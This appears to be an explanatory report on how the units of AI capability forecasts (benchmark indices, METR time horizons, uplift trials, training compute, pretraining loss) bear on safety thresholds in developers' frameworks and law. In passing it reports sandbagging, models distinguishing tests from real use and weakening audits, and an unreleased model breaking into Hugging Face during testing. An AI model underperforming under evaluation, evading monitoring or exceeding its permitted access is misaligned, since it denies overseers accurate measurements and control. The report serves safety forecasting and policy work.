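# Choosing the Units of AI Capability Forecasts for Safety Decisions

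## What a capability forecast is and what makes its unit useful

A capability forecast is a prediction about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by some date. A complete forecast specifies the systems it covers, a quantity, a level of that quantity, a date and a probability. For example, a forecast might give an even chance that some public model will score 90 percent on a certain programming test by the end of next year. The quantity is the forecast's unit. Forecasters have used many units, including a model's error in predicting text, the share of exam questions it answers correctly, its chess-style rating, the length of the tasks it can finish, how much money people pay for it, and how much it helps people attempting something dangerous.

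Investors and employers read such forecasts, and so do people responsible for safety. A developer may have promised stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain level of ability, called a risk threshold, or a regulator may demand a halt at that level. Safeguards can take months to build, so whoever builds them needs to know roughly when models will reach the threshold. They also need a forecast that can be resolved, meaning that someone can later judge it right or wrong by a rule fixed in advance.

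The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "unreliable measurement tools" among the key challenges for policymakers who work on capability forecasting. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations guided the report. It gives the example of a model that scores 90 percent on a programming benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) but may still be unable to build working software. The report adds that real-world effects would remain highly uncertain even if benchmark scores were easy to predict.

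### One forecast in two units

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and two research organisations measured it in different units. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number, fitted statistically to its scores on many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

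Epoch AI has since measured the pace of progress for the best models at 14 index points a year. A forecaster who expected that pace in August 2025 would have predicted that the best model of August 2026 would score 164, compared with 150 for GPT-5. That is a rise of 9 percent, and a busy official might well take no action on it.

The same forecast can be stated in hours. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points is 2.8 doublings, or a factor of about 7. The best model of August 2026 will therefore handle tasks of about 16 hours, seven times as long as GPT-5 could. Both versions describe the same expected models, but the official who took no action on the first might call a meeting about the second.

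Readers faced this puzzle in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this result did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. On the index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, above GPT-5.2's 153.3 but below the 155.1 that GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

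### How a model is made, and where each unit takes its reading

Units can also give different results because they measure a model at different stages of its life. Developers start building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, with pretraining. They train it to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then they refine it, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good outputs, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that works. The finished model's performance can also depend on how much computing it uses while answering, since more computing lets it write out longer chains of intermediate reasoning first. Developers also give it software that lets it browse the web, run programs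 and keep notes. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after pretraining and from computing at the time of use.

Pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, is measured before reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores, Epoch AI's index and time horizons usually come from the finished model, with whatever tools and computing power the testers allowed. Revenue and measured help to users come later still, when people work with the product. Pretraining loss therefore cannot reflect gains from reinforcement learning or longer thinking, and this has mattered in practice. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year among models without trained reasoning, and by 14 a year once the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

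Measurements of a finished model's capability depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get its best performance. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the surrounding software that suits it, and fixes spurious failures before running the main set. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough computing budget. A tester who cuts these steps short will underestimate the model's capability, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety decision.

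### What kind of claim a number supports

Measurement theory classifies scales by the claims they support. An ordinal scale, such as the finishing order of a race, ranks results without showing how far apart they are. The winner might have beaten the runner-up by a tenth of a second, while the third runner came in a minute later.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero point is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, and the first is no longer double the second. Duration is a ratio scale because it has a true zero. A runner who finishes a course in 20 minutes is twice as fast as one who takes 40, and that ratio is the same in seconds.

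Any relabelling of the numbers that keeps larger values larger preserves their order. Only relabellings that replace each number *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, also keep equal steps equal, and only those with *b* = 0 also preserve ratios.

The rise of 9 percent in the GPT-5 example therefore has no meaning. Epoch AI fixed its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, because those values were convenient. Had it chosen 30 and 50, the same 14 points would have been a rise of 28 percent. Epoch AI claims that equal steps are comparable, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Hours, unlike these scores, have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one task is seven times as long as another. But measuring time more carefully cannot establish whether a model with seven times the horizon is seven times as capable.

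It is easy to mistake the scale of a benchmark score for the scale of the ability behind it. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a mathematics benchmark with 300 problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which might reflect a broad advance in mathematics or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. The essay concludes that such scores can loosely rank models and mark milestones, but cannot show that progress is speeding up or half complete. It objects less to units that estimate a real-world quantity directly, such as time horizons.

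A unit that only puts capability levels in order is enough to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. The choice of scale matters more for predicting when a model will pass it, because forecasters usually extend a trend, and the trend's shape depends on the scale. Suppose the best time horizon was 1 hour two years ago, 2 hours last year and 4 hours now, and the threshold is 32 hours. Adding 2 hours a year, as happened last year, puts the crossing 14 years away, while continuing to double every year puts it 3 years away. If the doubling continues, a safety team that relied on the first forecast would have 11 fewer years to prepare than it expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of time horizons because progress is roughly a straight line on that scale.

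### Four tests

Even a unit with a sound scale is useful for a decision only if it tracks the risk threshold, can still measure progress as models improve, is hard to game, and gives a reading early enough to act on.

A unit can fail at tracking the capability that matters. Suppose a developer has promised to restrict its models once they can guide an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work, and it forecasts that moment by the score on a written biology exam. Over a year, the score rises from 61 to 64 percent. Over the same year, the models become good at looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and explaining what went wrong, a skill that untrained people badly need and the exam does not test. The models pass the threshold while the forecast still puts it years away. The opposite error is just as possible, with exam scores rising sharply while the models become no more helpful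 to untrained people. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that the results of tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

A unit loses its range through saturation, which happens when models score so close to a test's maximum that the test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose an agency forecasts hacking skill in points on a 200-question quiz, and three successive models score 194, 196 and 195. The newest may be far more skilled than the oldest, but the few questions that models still miss have errors in their answer keys, so greater skill can no longer raise the score. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, when every model fails the test.

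Even a unit with no upper limit can become hard to measure, because the test behind it has a limit. Task length in hours has no maximum, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The imaginary forecast about GPT-5's successors would have come due at almost exactly that point. A judge could have resolved it easily in index points, since the record at the end of July 2026 was 162.5, slightly short of 164, but resolving it in hours would have required an estimate at the edge of what METR can measure.

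Gaming means changing the measured number without changing the capability it stands for, and it can happen without bad intent. For example, a team might try variations on its training recipe and each week keep whichever does best on a public set of forty coding tasks. Even if nobody trained on the answers, after a year the recipe would suit those forty tasks, and the score would overstate how well the model would do on forty others. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry about time horizons. In 2025 the leading models had time horizons of 1 to 4 hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, all with public topics, so a developer could game the measure, "sometimes inadvertently".

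The number can also be too low. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging, and note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A company that must slow down at a threshold also has a reason to accept a low score. For safety decisions, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it brings safeguards too late rather than too soon.

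Timing here means lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the crossing of the threshold. Suppose a ministry will require new protections once AI-assisted fraud exceeds a certain sum in a year, and it relies on annual loss figures published each September for the previous calendar year. If losses pass that sum in February, the ministry finds out in September of the following year, nineteen months later, so its lead time is negative. The warning comes too late even though the unit measures the harm itself. Tests of models are much faster, but METR still needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement, and publication can come considerably later.

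### Why the tests conflict

The ministry's problem is typical. Whether a trained model leads to harm also depends on the tools around it, the people who use it, their skill, and the institutions that might stop them. A measurement close to the model can leave out all of these, which makes it inexpensive and available early but a poor guide to harm. Developers can read pretraining loss during training, but no particular value corresponds to a successful fraud. A trial comparing novices with and without the model comes much closer to measuring harm, but it requires a working model and volunteers, and its results come only after the volunteers finish. Statistics on actual damage are available only after people have been harmed.

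*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same trade when it recommends data on use and economic impact, which it calls "laggier and harder to measure, but generally more meaningful". Bengio and colleagues note that coding assistants took one to four years after release to reach wide use among software developers. Diagnostic systems that match humans in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. A forecaster who waits for widespread effects will learn about a capability years after a determined misuser could have had it.

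Other pairs of tests also conflict. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, so extending the range to month-long tasks would mean paying people for several month-long attempts, and models would keep improving in the meantime. Keeping tasks secret makes them harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are relevant to the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A unit that gives an early signal leaves more time to act but leads to more wrong decisions, whereas waiting for a later signal gives better grounds for a decision that may no longer help. Which mistake is worse depends on where the threshold lies and what has to happen when a model reaches it.

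## Stating the threshold on which the decision depends

Choosing a unit starts with the decision, because the condition that triggers it implies a unit. For example, if a company has promised stronger safeguards once its models can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, the unit is how much better amateurs do at this with the model than without it.

### What the developers have written

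Developers write most of these conditions themselves, in policy documents usually called safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on three dangers. The table paraphrases the thresholds collected in that paper and adds the unit each one implies.

| Danger | Anthropic (version 3.2, April 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | Implied unit |
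|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. A higher tier covers help to expert-backed teams | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021. A higher tier covers help to experts, or a model doing all the work | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Help to people; for DeepMind, also expected harm |
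| Cyberattack | No threshold since February 2026 | High: automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or the finding and exploiting of flaws. Critical: doing so against well-protected targets without human guidance | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Automation of a job for OpenAI; expected harm for DeepMind |
| Automated AI research | Double the rate of AI progress, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation | One model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Rate of progress |

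The three lower biological thresholds all concern uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. But only OpenAI's wording sets a fixed baseline, which is the tools available in 2021. Search engines and office software now contain AI, so if the baseline is whatever people can use today, models could help amateurs more every year while the measured uplift stayed flat.

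OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds describe what a model can do, while DeepMind's describes the damage that follows, so a model can meet OpenAI's without meeting DeepMind's. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned cyberattack but deferred setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the company's Critical cyber threshold, which meant OpenAI had to put stronger safeguards in place.

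All three companies state their AI research thresholds as rates of progress, but with different multiples and periods. Anthropic explains that double the rate means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's threshold is close to OpenAI's if "several months" is read as three, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed both yield 12 months of extra progress. They propose the fivefold version as a minimum for every company, measured on Epoch AI's index. By their calculation, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the earlier trend between November 2025 and April 2026, which is above Anthropic's twofold multiple but well below the proposed fivefold one.

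Anthropic's research threshold is also unusual because the company can cross it on an expectation alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it did so in November 2026. Because a forecast can trigger the response, the rule has some lead time built in.

Forecasters also have to say which version of a threshold they mean, because the text that defines "the Critical threshold", for example, may be replaced before a two-year forecast about it resolves. Anthropic (2026) brought five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety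 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### Putting numbers into a vague threshold

Very little of this wording contains a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company may be more exact in practice than in its framework, but outsiders can only forecast against the written text. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a framework is hard to violate when its commitments are vague.

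Anthropic's lower biological threshold, in short, covers a model that significantly helps people with basic training to make and use a weapon. To express this as a number that a forecaster can predict and a judge can check, someone has to specify a population, a task, a comparison and an effect size.

"Basic training" could mean a science degree and no laboratory work beyond coursework. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the task has to be a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills, with a deadline of perhaps eight weeks. The comparison group could have the same deadline and access to internet search, but no AI model. "Significantly" could mean that twice as many people finish with the model as without it, since Anthropic has used a doubling as the warning level in its own trials.

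The resulting threshold might be based on a trial of 200 science graduates, half of them chosen at random to use the model with its refusals switched off. The model would cross the threshold if at least twice as many graduates finished the procedure within eight weeks with the model as without it.

Suppose 10 of the 100 people without the model finish, and 20 of the 100 with it. The success rate doubles, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.0 to 4.1, so the model might make no difference or might quadruple the success rate. The threshold statement therefore also needs to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the threshold counts as reached only when the trial shows that the model helps, this result falls just short. If it counts as reached unless the trial rules out a doubling, the same result triggers the safeguards. Developers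 have sometimes taken the second approach. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as having reached its High biological threshold while stating that it had no definitive evidence.

The rewritten statement is also narrower than the original because it covers only the laboratory work. A weapon-maker must also obtain materials and deliver the weapon, so a model could meet the new statement before it met the old one. For a safety decision, a threshold that is met too early is probably better than one that is met too late.

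### Deriving the number from expected harm

A doubling is a convenient figure, but nothing about the danger singles it out. Anterola and colleagues try to work out from the harm itself where thresholds for misuse should lie. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. Then they multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 when any customer can use the model over the internet, 2 when anyone can download it, and almost 0 when it stays inside the company.

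For cyberattack, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten types of attack. One type is ransomware against large firms, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. Their table lists 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 10 percent more attempts and that 60 percent of those would succeed. The added harm from ransomware against large firms would then be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, they estimate that publicly releasing such a model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

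They compare this with $1 billion, the damage threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. To stay below that threshold, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have under public release.

These sums are fragile, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the inputs for the ten types so that the total would be $500 billion, and the release factors are their own guesses. The $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small crimes. The same method also gives $49.9 billion for a model that cannot complete a complex intrusion, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple fraud. A $1 billion limit would therefore have covered weaker models too, so forecasters cannot use it to tell when models become dangerous in a new way.

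The proposed cyber threshold uses a simulated corporate network rather than the dollar figures. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps, and a model reaches the threshold when it completes all of them in a share of attempts distinguishable from zero. The model has a fixed set of tools and a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of 10 attempts in February 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, completed 2. Mythos Preview completed 3 in an evaluation reported that month and 6 in a more recent one. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and restricted some uses to vetted customers. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions for Mythos Preview, the stronger model, were at the company's discretion. Under the proposed rule, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

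The fixed budget is essential, because models completed up to 59 percent more when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The statistical part of the rule works less well. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But a single success is enough to meet that requirement, since even 1 success in 10 attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. Whether a model passes therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of reaching the threshold in 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. Requiring a lower end above 5 percent would fix this, but a model would then need 3 successes in 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 would have missed that threshold.

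A count of completed attacks also gives little warning, because it was zero for every model until April 2026. The average number of steps that the best models completed was already rising before then, from 11 in November 2025 to 16 in February 2026. A forecaster could state the threshold in completed attacks and track the average number of steps to see whether models are getting closer to it.

Anterola and colleagues find that they cannot set a threshold for biology. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three quantities in the formula are hypothetical, and expert opinion about them cannot be checked against events. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Most existing tests cover the early stages, which depend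 on information, and models already score near the maximum on some of these tests. Further gains there add little to an attacker's overall chance of success. If attackers already succeed at planning 80 percent of the time, perfect help with planning raises their overall chance by at most a quarter. Researchers still lack an estimate of how much models help at the stages that depend on materials and practical skill, and a test of the whole sequence that other laboratories can repeat.

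### Training compute, the unit in the law

Lawmakers needed a quantity they could define exactly and check without running a laboratory. They chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

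The great advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Suppose a company plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A regulator can check this figure against the size of the data centre. No test of a finished model offers as much lead time. Training compute also has no ceiling, so it cannot saturate.

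A training-compute threshold is weak because it measures what goes into a model, and the link between that and what the model can do keeps changing. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a LessWrong note, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In the note, backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

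On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on that figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic has proposed a limit of 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects this limit to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

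Lowering the compute limit helps for a while. In the example Anthropic uses to explain its research threshold, better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, so dividing the limit by ten delays the problem by about two years. The lower limit also covers many weaker models. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers must test and report, since a mistake there leads to some paperwork. But using compute to forecast when models will become dangerous now also requires a forecast of how fast algorithms will improve. McCandlish wants regulators to look also at what models can do and at how fast AI is accelerating research.

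### Whether crossing a threshold should trigger anything by itself

A compute limit applies automatically to any model that exceeds it. People disagree about whether capability thresholds should work the same way. Stelling and colleagues favour "if-then" commitments, under which a measured risk reaching one level requires safeguards to reach another, or the company pauses development or deployment. They found that most frameworks instead attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like a pause, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. A company under commercial pressure can then decide, after seeing a result, that it does not matter much.

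The opposing view is that an indicator should inform people's judgement but not settle the matter alone. Anthropic's policy had moved towards this view by version 3.2, which no longer named in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a biological threshold and relied instead on a "compelling argument" about the risk. Anterola and colleagues want common numerical thresholds, and would use a score on a simulated network to set them and prompt closer scrutiny. But they too would leave the decision on release to a fuller assessment, because the score doesn't account for who can use the model or how well the safeguards work.

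Events in the spring of 2026 give some support to both sides. In April Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its higher biological threshold, many models already gave "significant help" to the actors it described, but argued that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about. In May it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). An automatic rule would have imposed the strictest safeguards because of a badly drafted sentence. But the company that judged the sentence badly drafted also had to bear the cost of the safeguards, and it made that judgment when its models had arguably met the threshold.

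The two positions are compatible if the automatic response is modest. A company could be required to delay a release if the model crosses a measured level, while outside experts examine the model and choose safeguards. The company could still judge an indicator to be poor, but could not quietly ignore it.

The dispute matters to forecasters because they would be predicting a measurement under an automatic rule, but a company's announcement if the decision involves judgement. The announcement also depends on how cautious the company is and how long its review takes. OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, and confirmed it on 1 September after more tests. A forecast that OpenAI would designate a Critical model by the end of August would have been wrong by one day.

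## Forecasting pretraining loss

A computer calculates pretraining loss while the model is still in training, without exam questions, graders or volunteers. Unlike a company's announcement, the result does not depend on how cautious anyone is. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a basis for common limits on AI development in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's Kaplan replied twelve days later that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. They disagree mainly about how closely loss measured this early tracks the abilities people worry about.

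### From next-word guesses to one number

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a long text that the model did not see in training, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

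loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens predicted, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same quantity.

Suppose a weak model gives these probabilities to the words of Raschka's sentence:

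| Word to predict | Probability given | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average loss is 3.30, so the perplexity is *e* to the power of 3.30, or about 27. A model choosing among 27 equally likely words each time would have about the same loss. If a better model raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.05 and left the others unchanged, the loss would fall to 2.77 and the perplexity to 16.

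Frontier models do far better than this, especially on code, which is more repetitive than conversation. GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's test set is about 0.904, a perplexity of about 2.5.

Pachocki prefers to describe training as compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. At a loss of 0.904, the average token takes 1.3 bits. Pachocki argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. If so, the best way to follow progress is to measure how well the model compresses data.

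### Predicting loss before the run ends

Loss is unusually easy to forecast over short periods, because it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data. Researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws. A simple one is

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *C* is the training compute. The developer finds *E*, *A* and α by training several small models and fitting a curve to their losses. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A fuller version has separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data:

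loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. If a developer runs out of new text, *D* stops growing, and making the model bigger reduces only the error in the *N* term.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations and measures losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. The simple formula fits these exactly with a floor of 0.60. The excess over the floor is 0.50, then 0.40, then 0.32, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess by a fifth. The formula predicts a loss of 0.805 for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is a hundred times larger than any the developer has tried. During that run, engineers can compare the measured loss with the predicted curve to notice early if training is going worse or better than expected.

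The same three measurements say little about the floor. A curve with a floor of 0.50 fits them almost as well:

| Training operations | Measured loss | Curve with floor 0.60 | Curve with floor 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.10 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 10²³ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.92 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 10²⁶ | (forecast) | 0.805 | 0.794 |
| 10³⁰ | (forecast) | 0.684 | 0.644 |

The two forecasts for the next big run differ by only 0.011, but they drift apart further out.

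Loss has a minimum, but nobody knows its value, whereas an exam has a known maximum of 100 percent. The minimum can't be zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum", and even the most capable model couldn't predict which. The minimum also differs from one text to another.

Scaling laws are also limited as forecasting tools because each one describes a single training recipe, and better algorithms or data selection produce a new curve. A company can forecast its next run from the curve it has already fitted, but a forecast for two years ahead has to include a guess about how algorithms and data selection will improve. The shorter forecast may be enough for a safety team that wants to know what it will face in the next few months.

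Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The dispute is about whether loss can also be used to set a safety limit.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same set of code, which came from its own codebase and was held out of training. Companies rarely publish such figures because, as Pachocki acknowledges, they show competitors how far ahead or behind a developer is.

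The early part of the curve is nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's products improved a great deal in those years, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from later stages of training and from longer reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The loss fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

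Pachocki extrapolates from this recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a loss of 0.693, so in that range the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. There is no mathematical reason to expect a model to become dangerous at a perplexity of 2 in particular.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal at length. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will arrive in the window and says that developers may not be testing for them now. He also expects current auditing methods to get worse as models become better at detecting tests. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding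 and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

He concedes four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Loss is hard to compare between companies.
- It is detached from evaluations on which anyone could act.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
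- Its floor is unknown.

The second and third matter most when choosing a unit. A developer whose threshold concerns biological weapons would have to explain why a loss of 0.70 should trigger safeguards and 0.71 should not.

Unlike compute limits, loss limits would account for gains from more efficient algorithms, because such gains would normally lower a model's loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who made this argument in a personal capacity, calling loss "directionally much better" than compute alone.

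### How fast loss is falling

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. METR left the internal model out of the fit.

The choice of trend line greatly affects a forecast. GPT-4.5's loss is about 0.876, which is 0.028 below GPT-4o's. A drop of that size takes about 15 months at the old pace (0.028 ÷ 0.022 = 1.27 years) and about 2 years at the new pace.

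The distance from GPT-4.5 to the top of Pachocki's window is 0.176. Covering that distance would take eight years at 0.022 a year and about 14 months at 0.156 a year. Someone forecasting in January 2026 with data from only the slow years would have concluded that there was plenty of time to invent a new way of monitoring models.

The new pace is uncertain. METR estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the old pace is held at 0.022 a year, getting from GPT-4.5 to the window would take between ten months and two years. The chart has only 13 models, so the steep part is based on few points.

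The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result. He also mentions a separate concern, which is that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new tokeniser cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss would look worse than it should. Part of the flat stretch would then be an artefact, and the later acceleration would be a smaller break from the earlier trend.

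Capability indices raise a different doubt about the break in loss. METR expected that the break might also show up in measures of finished models, but Techkoll reports no matching break in Epoch AI's index or METR's own. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. OpenAI may have improved mainly in its models' use of extra tokens while loss was flat, and then improved faster in text prediction. Both indices let models write as many tokens as are useful, so scores would have risen steadily throughout.

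gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane account of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the steep line records a company clearing a backlog. The pace should slow once the backlog is gone, and anyone who extends the line for several years will predict dates that are too early.

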